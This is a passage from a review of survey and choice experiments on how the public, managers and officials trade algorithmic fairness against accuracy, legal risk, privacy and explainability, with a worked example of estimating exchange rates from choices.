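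People in the specific-context arm saw only how many defendants each tool would release, with no information about public safety. The researchers left out performance measures because they thought any single one would be misleading and a full set would overwhelm respondents. None of the written answers suggested that people wanted more information before deciding. Even so, respondents had to guess how each tool would affect crime. Someone who expects the race-specific tool to predict better will expect less crime, while someone who sees it as a racial quota may expect more, so their answers would rest on different assumptions about public safety.

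It is also unclear how long the shift lasts. The survey took about ten minutes, the researchers didn't contact respondents again, and nobody appears to have published a follow-up. People outside the experiment would also hear the case for blinding, so the immediate effect of a one-sided argument is a poor guide to what the public would think after a long debate.

Nyarko and colleagues propose a policy that depends less on these uncertainties. Developers would build a blind and a group-specific version of each tool, and policymakers would use the group-specific one only if it benefits the protected group. The researchers also suggest keeping blinding as the default and demanding strong evidence for exceptions, since people could abuse a general permission to use race. It is uncertain whether US courts would allow this.

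### Approval that depends on accuracy

*The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), asked people directly whether new facts would change their judgements. It surveyed 100 US workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk about nine pieces of information that a tool could use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. The workers said whether using each one was fair, whether it would be fair if it made the predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk. The table gives the share who answered "fair" for six of the nine.

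| Information | No further facts | If more accurate | If it increases the racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Degree of the charge | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Approval of using race doubled, and approval of using gender more than doubled, on the condition that they improved accuracy. These answers are compatible with fixed weights, because the workers stated in advance what they would accept under different facts. Even if predictions improved, 58% thought using race would be unfair.

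The disparity question helps explain why Nyarko and colleagues saw so little reaction to bad news about race-specific tools. Approval of using race fell by only 4 percentage points if it increased the disparity, while approval of using the degree of the charge fell by 16 points. The small fall for race is weak evidence that people already expected race to increase the disparity, because few people supported using race in the first place. In both cases, about a fifth of supporters withdrew their approval.

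Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also used the workers' answers to estimate how much opposition a complete tool could face. They trained a classifier on each of the 512 combinations of the nine pieces of information. The most accurate one was right about 68% of the time, but only 12% of the workers thought all the information it used was fair. That share rose to 34% when the researchers included workers who would accept information if it improved accuracy. A classifier that used only the number of prior offences was right 63% of the time, and 95% of the workers accepted it.

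None of the questions mentioned the size of the accuracy gain. Someone who agrees to use race "if it makes the estimation more accurate" may imagine a large improvement and object to using race for a gain of one point. The workers also answered the three questions together, so they could easily see that the researchers were interested in whether their answers differed.

Two years later, the same team found a similar pattern with 200 workers for each piece of information. This second study, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, also covered predictions of whether people stopped by New York police were carrying an illegal weapon. Very liberal workers withdrew their approval over increased disparities much more than very conservative ones did. The team excluded workers whose answers moved in an unexpected direction, such as those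 who approved of some information only if it increased disparities. These were fewer than 5% of the workers, but excluding them makes the pattern look slightly tidier than it was.

### Seeing a cost on each side

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) gave 502 Mechanical Turk workers a choice between two models for granting bail, each with a visible fault. In one comparison, a race-blind model grants bail to 65% of one racial group and 41% of the other, while a model that uses race grants it to 53% of both. Other comparisons pair a race-blind model with one that is equally accurate for both groups, or one that wrongly denies bail to both at equal rates.

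Harrison and colleagues found no statistically significant preference in any of the comparisons that involved the use of race, and in each of them at least 24% of participants favoured each side. Their analysis doesn't support a conclusion as clear as that of Nyarko and colleagues, who describe the results as a general preference for blind algorithms, even when these lead to disparities. With only about 40 people per comparison, the study could have missed a modest preference for blinding. But support was probably much lower than the 90% that Nyarko and colleagues found when people knew nothing about the effects. The two samples differ, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the view that support for blinding falls once people can see its downsides.

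Participants agreed more when they had to choose between equal accuracy and equal rates of wrongly denied bail. More than half preferred the equal error rates, and fewer than a fifth preferred equal accuracy.

The direction of a disparity also mattered. When participants rated each model alone, before comparing the pair, only one model received clearly favourable fairness ratings. It was race-blind and granted bail to more Black than white defendants, and 81% of those who saw it called it mostly or completely fair. A race-blind model with the opposite disparity did not get such ratings. Some participants concluded from a model's unequal results that it was not really race-blind. One wrote that race supposedly wasn't a factor, "but clearly it is".

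Many participants wanted neither model. In 8 of the 12 versions of the experiment, they significantly preferred a human judge, mostly because a judge can consider each case individually. They were shown the flaws of both models but no error rates or disparities for human judges.

Information about a disparity can also make people more willing to accept it. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most with some knowledge of machine learning, to rate cancer-detection models. When participants did not know how well models worked for each race separately, they gave the best ratings to a model that was equally accurate for both. In other questions, when they learned, for instance, that a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, they gave the highest average ratings to a combined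 model that kept this difference.

Participants even tended to rate it above a model that was 88% accurate for both races, which would be better for Race B and no worse for Race A. This is strange if they took the options at face value, though the difference in ratings was often too small to be conclusive. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate accuracies as a reference point. Participants also seem to have considered why the accuracies differed. If Race A had higher accuracy and much more training data, they had no clear preference for keeping the gap in accuracy, perhaps because more data for Race B might remove it. They were more willing to keep the gap if the race with more data had the lower accuracy, which suggests that its cases are harder to predict.

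These findings need confirmation, because only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey completed it and passed the quality checks. But they suggest that some people who learn of a disparity may not see it as a drawback.

### Information that changed little

Telling people about injustice doesn't necessarily make them support a remedy. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment on hiring and another on bail, with 1,193 Americans in total. Some participants read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination against marginalised groups in the field. Others only rated how fair the field was, or went straight to the description of an algorithm. The algorithm either favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured historically privileged groups, or treated everyone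 equally. A control version didn't specify how it treated different groups.

The type of algorithm had a large effect on people's ratings, but reading about injustice had no statistically significant effect on people's support for any of the algorithms or on how fair, trustworthy or objective they found them. The researchers planned for samples large enough to detect a small-to-medium effect, so they could have missed a small one. In the hiring experiment, the people who read about injustice were recruited a week after the others, which makes that comparison less reliable than the one for bail.

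People's politics and race mattered more. In hiring, liberals rated an algorithm that favours marginalised groups about as highly as one that treats everyone equally, while conservatives rated it about as badly as one that favours privileged groups. In the bail experiment, non-white participants were more positive than white participants about an algorithm that favours marginalised groups. Liberals also named more groups as marginalised when asked. Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about these algorithms partly because they disagree about who needs help.

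The two paragraphs may have failed partly because they contained little new information. The description of the algorithm already mentioned that it favoured groups with a history of discrimination against them, and about 82% of all participants named racial minorities when asked who is marginalised. The paragraphs also revealed nothing about what the algorithm would do.

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) found no overall change in people's ratings of a model after telling them that its decisions could be arbitrary. Their paper, *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, examines model multiplicity, in which equally accurate models make different decisions about the same person. A job applicant may fail to get an interview only because the company happened to pick one model over another. The researchers analysed answers from 358 Americans, each of whom considered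 one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline seats. Participants rated a model, learned that an equally good second model often made different decisions, and then rated the original again.

Average ratings barely changed (p = 0.703), whether the stakes were high or low, but two small changes offset each other in that average. On a seven-point scale, participants became about 0.12 points less confident that the model would make good and fair decisions, and about 0.13 points more willing to say that using it was appropriate. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the difference between the two changes is unlikely to be due to chance.

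The design may also have hidden part of the reaction. Participants had already learned what multiplicity is, and that it is common, when they gave their "before" ratings. Just before the "after" ratings, they had to propose a way of deciding cases on which the models disagreed, so some may have rated the system as they imagined it with their own solution in place.

In the next part of the survey, a choice experiment, participants made eight choices between pairs of solutions, some of which came with a small cost, such as $5 more for an airline ticket. When they had the option to let a human expert decide disputed cases, they chose it 79.5% of the time. They chose a random outcome only 27.9% of the time it was offered, although some philosophers consider it the fairest solution. Participants also disliked using the original model's decision, which is what developers normally do. They generally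 preferred solutions without an extra cost, but for tumour detection, access to preventive care and job probation, the cost made no clear difference.

So people may want an organisation to change what it does even if their ratings of its model stay the same. These choices don't prove that learning about multiplicity made people want the change, because everyone who made them had the information. Harrison and colleagues' participants also preferred human judges, though they heard nothing about multiplicity.

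### Why some information changes minds

These studies differ most clearly in whether people learned what an option would do to an outcome they cared about. Nyarko and colleagues' respondents learned that blinding could hurt the people they expected it to protect. Lima and colleagues' participants read about past and present injustice but learned nothing new about the algorithm's effects. In terms of the lender's formula, the experts' argument changed people's estimate of the gap. The paragraphs on injustice were closer to an attempt to raise the weight on that gap, and they had no measurable effect.

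The race-specific risk tool is also easier to reconcile with equal treatment than an algorithm that favours marginalised groups. The experts argued that two defendants with the same arrests pose different risks, and that using race corrects the error of scoring them the same. The algorithm that Lima and colleagues described prefers one of two people with similar qualifications. People who want decisions to depend only on individual merit or risk could accept the corrected risk tool but reject that algorithm.

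Multiplicity has no obvious victim. If two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, replacing one with the other helps her and probably hurts someone else. Nyarko and colleagues asked people to choose between two tools, whereas Meyer and colleagues' before-and-after questions asked for ratings of one model. People also have little idea how much disagreement between models is normal, so multiplicity is hard to evaluate alone. That difficulty could also explain why participants showed strong preferences only once they could compare solutions.

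Expert endorsement probably explains some, but not all, of the shift that Nyarko and colleagues found. Even among people who had read no expert's argument, support for race-specific tools rose with the release rate. The workers surveyed by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also approved of using race twice as often when the only added condition was that it improved accuracy.

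## Experiments with managers and officials

Participants in most of the experiments on blinding and disparities had nothing to lose by their answers, but managers and officials often do. If a bank's manager chooses a lending model with an approval gap, a rejected applicant may sue or a newspaper may publish the gap. If she replaces a model, the bank has to pay for the change. The lender's formula can include these costs as one more term:

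score = accuracy − *w* × gap − *c*

Here *c* is the harm a choice does to the manager or the bank through lawsuits, bad press and disruption, expressed in points of accuracy. Switching models does some of this harm, which favours the model the bank already uses. If the harm from replacing model A with model B equals 3 points, the break-even weight doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

Legal risk can also lead a manager to reject a model that is more accurate and has a smaller approval gap than the loan officers it would replace. Suppose the bank's loan officers are right 85 times in 100 and have a gap of 25 points, which outsiders would find hard to prove. Model A is right 90 times in 100 and has a gap of 20 points, but its gap is on record, and the manager thinks the risk of a lawsuit is as bad as losing 7 points of accuracy. Model A then scores 83 − 20*w* and the loan officers score 85 − 25*w*, so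 she keeps the loan officers if her *w* is below 0.4. In this example, only managers who care less about the gap reject the model over it, even though rejecting it looks like a sign of caring about equality.

### When the alternative is more biased

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, gave a similar choice to US adults with management experience. They ran two studies in January 2020, each with about 500 people from Prolific, which recruits paid survey participants. In the first study, 49% said they worked, or might work, in roles that involve such decisions, compared with 40% in the second.

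Every participant considered two cases. In one, a technology company could use an algorithm to score job applications from software engineers, but critics pointed out that 71% of the people it recommended were men. In the other, a large bank could use an algorithm for small-business loans, but it charged Latinx and African-American borrowers about 3.2 basis points more interest than white borrowers. The researchers took these disparities from studies of real hiring and lending, where the disparities under the existing process were larger.

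Both figures are hard to judge alone. The hiring case didn't give the share of men among the applicants, so a manager couldn't tell whether 71% was high. And 3.2 basis points is 0.032 percentage points, or about $32 a year on a loan of $100,000.

A random third of the managers also saw the disparity in the status quo, the process the company would keep if it rejected the algorithm. Another third could click to see it, and the rest read nothing about it. All the managers then said how strongly they would recommend the algorithm over the status quo, how likely the algorithm was to cause a lawsuit or bad press over fairness, and how damaging that would be. They answered again after imagining that engineers had spent six months trying to fix the problem.

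In the first study, some managers also read an opinion piece between the two cases. The "fatalistic" one, from *Fortune*, presented bias in AI as unavoidable. The "counterfactual" one, from *Harvard Business Review*, argued that a biased algorithm can still be better than people who are more biased.

Cowgill and colleagues report the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a manager in the middle who moves up by 0.65 standard deviations overtakes about 24% of the others.

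| What managers saw | Recommendation to adopt | Expected chance of lawsuit or bad press | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, Study 1 | +0.65 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| Status quo, Study 2 | +0.55 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| Counterfactual op-ed | +0.19 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Fatalistic op-ed | −0.28 | +0.19 | +0.06 |

Managers who saw only the algorithm's disparity were much less willing to adopt it than those who also saw the existing process's disparity, although rejecting it meant keeping the process with the larger disparity. The effect is measured in standard deviations, so it doesn't show how many managers rejected the algorithm. Seeing the comparison affected recommendations more than imagining a better algorithm did. Among managers who hadn't seen the status quo, imagining six months of engineering work raised recommendations by 0.45 standard deviations in the first study and 0.32 in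 the second.

The simplest explanation is that managers' beliefs changed. Some managers may have assumed that the existing process was fair, and the participants who preferred human judges in the bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues may have made a similar assumption. Evaluability would also predict the result, because the status quo gives managers a benchmark for an unfamiliar number. Cowgill and colleagues didn't ask what managers believed about the existing process, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

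The managers who chose to click recommended the algorithm about as strongly as those who saw the comparison automatically. But this result covers only people who clicked, according to a table note in Cowgill and colleagues' online appendix, and people who look for a comparison may differ from those who don't. The managers who declined to click seem to be in the comparison group for both results, so even the figures of 0.65 and 0.55 don't come from a perfectly random comparison.

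Recommendations were 0.47 standard deviations higher among readers of the counterfactual op-ed than among readers of the fatalistic one (p = 0.00003). Compared with reading nothing, the fatalistic op-ed clearly lowered recommendations, but the increase from the counterfactual one could be due to chance. Imagining the engineering work barely changed either effect. Activists who emphasise that bias is inescapable may therefore lead a company to abandon an algorithm that would have reduced its disparities.

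### How much does fear of lawsuits explain?

In every row of the table, managers who were more willing to adopt the algorithm also expected less legal trouble. Cowgill and colleagues see fear of legal trouble as a likely reason for the managers' choices. They also point out that human judgements are harder to audit, so a company that goes back to human review may reduce its risk of a lawsuit without reducing its disparities. The invented manager who keeps her loan officers is in this situation.

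But fear of lawsuits probably isn't the whole explanation. Seeing the status quo lowered the expected chance of a lawsuit only half as much in the second study as in the first, yet it raised recommendations almost as much. The causation could also run the other way, since people who like an algorithm may expect fewer complaints about it. An experiment could test this by varying the legal risk, for instance by telling some managers that a court had approved the algorithm.

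The second study also tested whether mathematics makes an argument more persuasive. Managers read a report for or against the algorithm by an invented expert called Taylor, who either had a PhD in sociology and wrote in plain words or had a PhD in physics and repeated the same points in mathematical notation. Managers who read the favourable report in plain words recommended the algorithm 1.1 standard deviations more strongly than those who read the critical one, a very large difference.

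The effect of the mathematics is much less certain. When managers had to choose between the algorithm and the status quo, the mathematics lowered recommendations by 0.21 if the report was critical. If the report was favourable, the effect was about 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). Cowgill and colleagues write that the mathematics raised recommendations by 0.27 when the report was favourable, but in the results table 0.27 is the difference between the two effects, so the effect on the favourable report is 0.27 − 0.21. When managers gave their recommendation on a scale, the mathematics made no clear difference with either report.

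In the answers to the forced choice, some effects also change sign after the imagined engineering work but stay almost the same size, which is odd. Mathematics in the critical report lowered support for the algorithm by 0.21 before that work and raised it by 0.22 afterwards, and the effects of both op-eds reverse in the same way. Reversals this exact seem more likely to come from a mistake in the data than from people changing their minds. The results for the status quo and the op-eds in the table above come from other questions, which don't have this pattern.

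None of these managers had to face a real lawsuit, consult a company's lawyers or persuade a colleague, and more than half didn't say that their work involved such decisions. The cases were also about adopting a new algorithm. A company that already runs one has a reason to keep it, because switching would cost money, so news of a disparity might have less effect there.

### Choosing not to know

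Managers can respond to a comparison only if they look at it. Some results weakly suggest that managers who had read the fatalistic op-ed were less interested in seeing the status quo. Hiring provides stronger evidence that people avoid useful information.

Suppose an interview unfairly gives men 10 extra points. A man scores 80 and a woman scores 76. His corrected score is 70, so she is the better candidate. A manager who doesn't know their gender can't make the correction and will hire the man.

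*Bias is not color blind* (Rabinovitch, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 3,621 participants, who included hiring professionals and lay people. The study is a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. Participants had to select the best candidate and could choose whether to see the candidates' race or gender. They knew that the selection test was biased, and the researchers explained how to correct for it. Even so, more than 50% chose not to see the information. When the bias came from the situation, such as the time of day of the test, only 30% chose not to see the relevant information.

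People who didn't look expressed more concern about their social image and self-image. The Amsterdam School of Economics, where three of the four researchers work, describes the motive as reputational rather than moral. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers measured these concerns but don't appear to have varied them, and someone who worries about her self-image may dislike judging people by race even if nobody finds out.

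Some participants may also have found it less natural to correct for a personal trait. In *Achieving More With Less*, Rabinovitch, Bereby-Meyer and Budescu (2020) had 357 people choose between two candidates, one of whom had an unfair advantage. Participants tended to pick that candidate, but less so when the advantage came from the situation, probably because correcting for it was then more intuitive. This explanation is less convincing for the later study, because its participants had instructions for making the correction.

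Fear for one's reputation is at least realistic, since job seekers in the 2025 study thought that a manager who looked up candidates' gender was more biased than one who looked up facts about the situation. The fairer decision can therefore have a larger *c*, even when the manager understands why it is fairer. This may be why the explanation was less effective here than the experts' argument was with Nyarko and colleagues' respondents, who chose a tool for a court and didn't have to look up anyone's race themselves.

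The default also affects what information people choose to see. *'Opting in' to see information can reduce hiring bias* (Greco, 2023) describes a study in which people chose which facts about job applicants to see. They chose potentially biasing facts, such as a name or picture, least often when they had to opt in and were choosing for someone else, and most often when they had to opt out and were choosing for themselves. An opt-in default helps if the main danger is a prejudiced manager, but if the test itself is biased, the default could keep managers from correcting it.

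Revealing a hidden trade-off can change people's decisions even when money gives them another reason to ignore it. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to make decisions about real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising advice if they saw an explanation revealing that it penalised non-white or female borrowers.

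In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Some participants earned a bonus if the borrower repaid, while others' pay didn't depend on repayment. In a version that drew attention to fairness, those with the bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The difference almost vanished when the explanation contained arbitrary details instead of race and gender, which suggests that participants with the bonus weren't just trying to save time.

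Some avoidance is unintentional. Chan's second experiment had no conflict between profit and fairness. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap was why an AI had rated a loan as high-risk. They then found out that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they could now disregard the rating if it was based on the gap. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers walked them through this reasoning, in which case it rose by 23.7%.

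When a bank puts its approval gaps on an optional page for loan officers, the officers with the most to gain from the model may therefore be the least likely to open the page. If few officers change their decisions, the bank learns little about how they would weigh the gaps after seeing them.

### Officials and the size of an effect

Officials who look at the evidence still have to judge how much a number matters. Researchers know surprisingly little about how policymakers weigh a programme's effectiveness against considerations such as cost and feasibility, according to The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026). Toma and Bell ran one of the few experiments on a related question, reported in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2022), with 191 US federal employees at 22 agencies. Most were senior, and all worked with evidence about government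 programmes.

Each official read about six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost, from under $1,000 to $1 billion, at which each would be worth funding. Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether the evidence was about the final goal or an intermediate step. For example, a programme might reach a million people and get an extra 10% of them to click on an advertisement for a health group. If one in 100 of those people then joins and the effect lasts a year, the impact is 1,000 person-years. The best version of each programme had 1,000 times the impact of the worst.

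The researchers used an elasticity to measure how strongly officials' valuations of a programme responded to its impact. At an elasticity of 1, officials would value a programme with ten times the impact ten times as highly. Their elasticity was 0.33, so they valued it only about twice as highly. If they respond to disparities in the same way, an approval gap of 20 points would trouble them only about twice as much as a gap of 2 points.

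Toma and Bell tested two displays that might help. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other was a calculator that converted each possible budget into an annual cost per person helped. They repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public and, for some decisions, showed both displays together.

| Display | Elasticity, officials | Elasticity, public |
|---|---|---|
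| One programme, no aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Impact calculator | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Both aids together | not tested | 0.60 |

Officials who saw the versions side by side valued a programme almost four times as much when it had ten times the impact. The difference between officials and the public without an aid could be due to chance (p = 0.147), but officials judging programmes in their own field responded more to impact than those who weren't.

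The calculator gave officials no new facts and only did arithmetic that they could have done themselves, so its effect is hard to describe as either belief change or weight change. More likely, officials already cared about impact but struggled to turn three separate numbers into a price. A follow-up with another 250 members of the public supports this. When Toma and Bell asked how much a programme's value should rise if its impact rises tenfold, the most common answer was tenfold, far more than people's own valuations rose.

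Both displays mainly lowered officials' valuations of weak programmes and hardly changed those of the strongest ones. Officials who had used the aids were no more sensitive to impact when they next judged a programme without one. The effect of a single training session on an algorithm's trade-offs might fade in the same way, so it seems safer to show the comparison on the screen where officials make the decision.

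However, a stronger response isn't always better. Officials who saw two versions side by side clearly noticed which was better, but distinguished less well between a programme with a tenth of the best one's impact and one with a thousandth. Toma and Bell also warn that an aid can lead people to give too much weight to whatever it makes easy to judge. They found a hint of this with programmes whose main benefits come later. The aids seemed to make officials pay more attention to how long early effects lasted, although that matters less for such programmes.

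The officials are a better sample than online participants for studying government decisions, but only 13% of the 1,469 people invited completed the survey. Evaluation staff at the agencies suggested many of the names, so the sample probably leans towards people who take evidence seriously. Other officials may respond even less to impact. On the other hand, real funding decisions can take months and involve colleagues who might catch a mistake.

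Officials' real decisions also involve politics, which the experiment left out, as Markus Goldstein points out in the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* An official may get the same credit for launching a programme whether it helps a thousand people or a million. If so, she has a reason to pay little attention to impact, and a calculator would not remove that reason.

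## Choice experiments that price one goal against another

The officials in Toma and Bell's experiment struggled to turn several facts about a programme into one price. A lender's staff would probably find it as hard to say how many points of accuracy they would give up to narrow an approval gap by one point. In a choice experiment, researchers work out this number from the options people choose instead of asking for it directly.

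### From choices to an exchange rate

The researcher first chooses the features that differ between the options, called attributes, and a few levels for each. For lending models, the attributes could be accuracy, with levels of 84, 87 and 90 right decisions in 100, and the approval gap, with levels of 5, 10 and 20 points. These levels give nine possible models. The researcher groups them into choice sets, usually pairs, and each respondent picks one model from each of perhaps eight pairs.

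A logit model then links the levels to the choices. It assigns every option a value, for example:

value = 0.10 × accuracy − 0.04 × gap

The numbers 0.10 and −0.04, invented here, are the coefficients. They give model A (90 right decisions, a gap of 20 points) a value of 8.2 and model B (87 and 5) a value of 8.5. People don't always choose the option with the higher value, because their choices also depend on things the researcher can't see, such as a lapse of attention or a personal reason. The logit model therefore predicts a probability:

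chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(value of B − value of A))

The difference in value is 0.3, so the chance is 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 43%.

The exchange rate is the ratio of the two coefficients. Widening the gap by one point lowers a model's value by 0.04, which 0.4 points of accuracy would offset (0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4). This corresponds to a *w* of 0.4 in the lender's formula, twice the break-even weight of 0.2. Under that formula everyone would choose model B, but the logit model predicts that 43% would choose A.

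The researcher infers how much people value each goal from their choices. Suppose two models both have a gap of 5 points, one is right 90 times in 100 and the other 87 times, and about 57% of people choose the more accurate one. That share implies that three points of accuracy add about 0.3 to a model's value, or 0.10 per point. Now suppose A is three points more accurate than B but has a gap 15 points larger, and 43% choose A. The larger gap must lower A's value by 0.6, or 0.04 per point, to turn its 0.3 advantage into a 0.3 disadvantage. With more pairs, software finds the coefficients that make all the observed choices most likely.

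These invented respondents are rather careless, since 43% of them pick a less accurate model that has no advantage. More careful people would have larger coefficients. If both coefficients doubled, only 35% would choose model A, but the exchange rate would still be 0.4. So if fewer people choose A after a disclosure, it may only be because respondents are paying more attention. To detect a change in weights, researchers should compare exchange rates as well as shares.

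The levels also have to vary independently. Suppose every model in the survey gains one point of accuracy for each five points of gap, as happens between B and A. Coefficients of 0.20 and −0.06 would then predict the same choices as 0.10 and −0.04, although the first pair implies an exchange rate of 0.3 and the second implies 0.4. Surveying more people would not show which rate is right.

### An AI that favours brunettes

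In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States to choose between fairness, accuracy, privacy and security in automated decisions. They randomly assigned each person to one of four scenarios, in which an AI helped decide prison sentences, health insurance premiums, mortgage rates or whom to hire. About half the people in each scenario answered questions that set fairness against the other goals.

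These participants read that the AI favoured brunettes, even high-risk ones, and that its developer had modified it to fix this. They then learned of a side effect. In the question about accuracy, the modification made the AI misjudge people who deserved better, for example by giving low-risk prisoners longer sentences. Participants chose which of four versions the developer should use.

| Version of the AI | Prison | Insurance | Mortgage | Hiring |
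|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours brunettes, otherwise correct | 45% | 45% | 43% | 37% |
| Moderately favours them, slightly incorrect | 35% | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| Slightly favours them, moderately incorrect | 9% | 11% | 8% | 13% |
| Doesn't favour them, highly incorrect | 10% | 10% | 16% | 18% |

When the first two rows are added together, 80% put accuracy first in the prison scenario, 78% in insurance, 75% in mortgages and 68% in hiring. Bosri and colleagues treat hiring as an exception, because the most accurate version was not significantly more popular there than chance would predict. But the test statistic was 2.47, just short of the required 2.50, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the four scenarios (p = 0.70). The hiring result is therefore weak evidence that people care more about fairness in some settings than in others.

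The answers can't show how much accuracy participants would trade for fairness, because the two always change together across the four versions. The levels are also described in words, without numbers, so a participant who imagines that a "highly incorrect" AI is wrong half the time could care a great deal about bias and still reject that version.

Bosri and colleagues chose hair colour so that participants would think about the principle of bias rather than stereotypes about which groups usually win or lose. They chose the word "favours" because harsher wording might have pushed people towards the socially respectable answer. Both decisions probably made the bias easier to accept. Unlike a bank that favours white applicants, one that favours brunettes doesn't add to a long history of discrimination.

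The wording also says who benefits from the bias but not who is harmed. Some participants reasoned that favouring one group is milder than marginalising another, and that the AI would at least be right about everyone else. Bosri and colleagues point out that the consequences are much the same. When a weaker candidate gets a job for being brunette, a better candidate loses it. The inaccurate versions, by contrast, have obvious victims. Participants also had to imagine being the applicant or prisoner, which gave brunettes a selfish reason to accept the bias, and the survey didn't ask participants their hair colour.

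The majorities who preferred accuracy were therefore responding to a mild and unfamiliar bias. Their choices don't show that most people would accept a model that favours men or white applicants. An experiment could test this by replacing brunettes with men for a random half of the participants.

The privacy questions give another reason for caution. In the mortgage scenario, 57% of participants (compared with 50% if they had answered at random) accepted strong or moderate bias to stop the bank from learning how many women were in the AI's training data. That information seems unlikely to hurt anyone, so these participants either gave the hair-colour bias very little weight or found the question confusing.

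People's choices varied more when the modified AI could reveal a secret about an individual. In hiring, 76% preferred less bias even if the employer might discover that an applicant had a criminal record. In the mortgage scenario, 60% accepted more bias to keep the bank from discovering that an applicant belonged to a minority group. The setting and the secret changed together, so either could explain the difference. But some participants wrote that employers should know about criminal records, so they did not see the side effect as a drawback.

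Participants tended to value security more than fairness but less than accuracy. Most of those in the prison and mortgage scenarios would accept bias to prevent employees from manipulating the AI against people with blue eyes, partly because they saw manipulation as deliberate and bias as a technical flaw. When other participants had to choose between security and accuracy, 60% to 74% preferred accuracy, depending on the scenario.

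### Accuracy against explanations

Some AI systems are so complex that even their engineers can't explain their decisions, but simpler systems that people can understand are sometimes less accurate. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, using seven surveys with 2,475 people in total. On average, 261 Americans rated the importance of an AI being explainable at least 3.7 out of 5, whether the AI was 60% or 90% accurate.

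The researchers then gave 112 other people a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite properties. The average answer leaned towards accuracy. A further survey of 1,344 people found nearly the same average.

Nussberger and colleagues conclude that people sacrifice explainability for accuracy, but the preference for accuracy was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless, so anyone who took the labels literally and put the slider near the middle was giving up a lot of accuracy for an explanation. The slider also had no numbers, and it linked the two attributes as rigidly as the versions in the brunette survey did. The instructions may also have biased answers toward accuracy by defining it as making fewer mistakes.

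People rated explainability as more important when an AI decided something with high stakes, such as who gets a vaccine in a dangerous flu season, than when the stakes were low. Yet higher stakes also made people move the slider further towards accuracy. Both results can hold because high stakes can make both properties more important but raise the importance of accuracy more. A developer who looked only at the explainability ratings would therefore predict the wrong choice.

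People responded more to the stakes when they could compare high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the same application, as evaluability would predict. The 112 people saw both versions of every application. In the larger survey, each person saw only one level of stakes, and the effect was about a third smaller.

People who have days to think about the trade-off don't always put accuracy first. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. In each, 18 members of the public spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. The jurors then voted for one of three systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, B gave a partial explanation and matched the expert, and C gave no explanation but was more accurate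 than the expert.

| Use of AI | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

High stakes can't explain this pattern, because a decision about a suspected offender can matter as much as a medical one. The jurors' reasons suggest that they considered how useful an explanation would be. They heard that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors made the diagnosis, and one group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know how the balls were drawn. But a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve, and an offender may learn what to change. Jurors also thought that data on hiring and crime were more likely to be biased, which an explanation could help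 people notice.

These reasons are partly beliefs about what explanations can achieve. A juror could give people's welfare the same weight in all four cases and still vote differently because she expects an explanation to do more good in some of them. The same three levels of accuracy and explanation can therefore produce different exchange rates even when the underlying values are the same.

Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison between medicine and the other fields. The witnesses on the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, who could describe the consequences of a wrong decision. The witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice represented recruiters and other users of the systems, not job applicants or offenders. The study also had only 36 jurors, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry,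 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems.

### Judging a company for its choice

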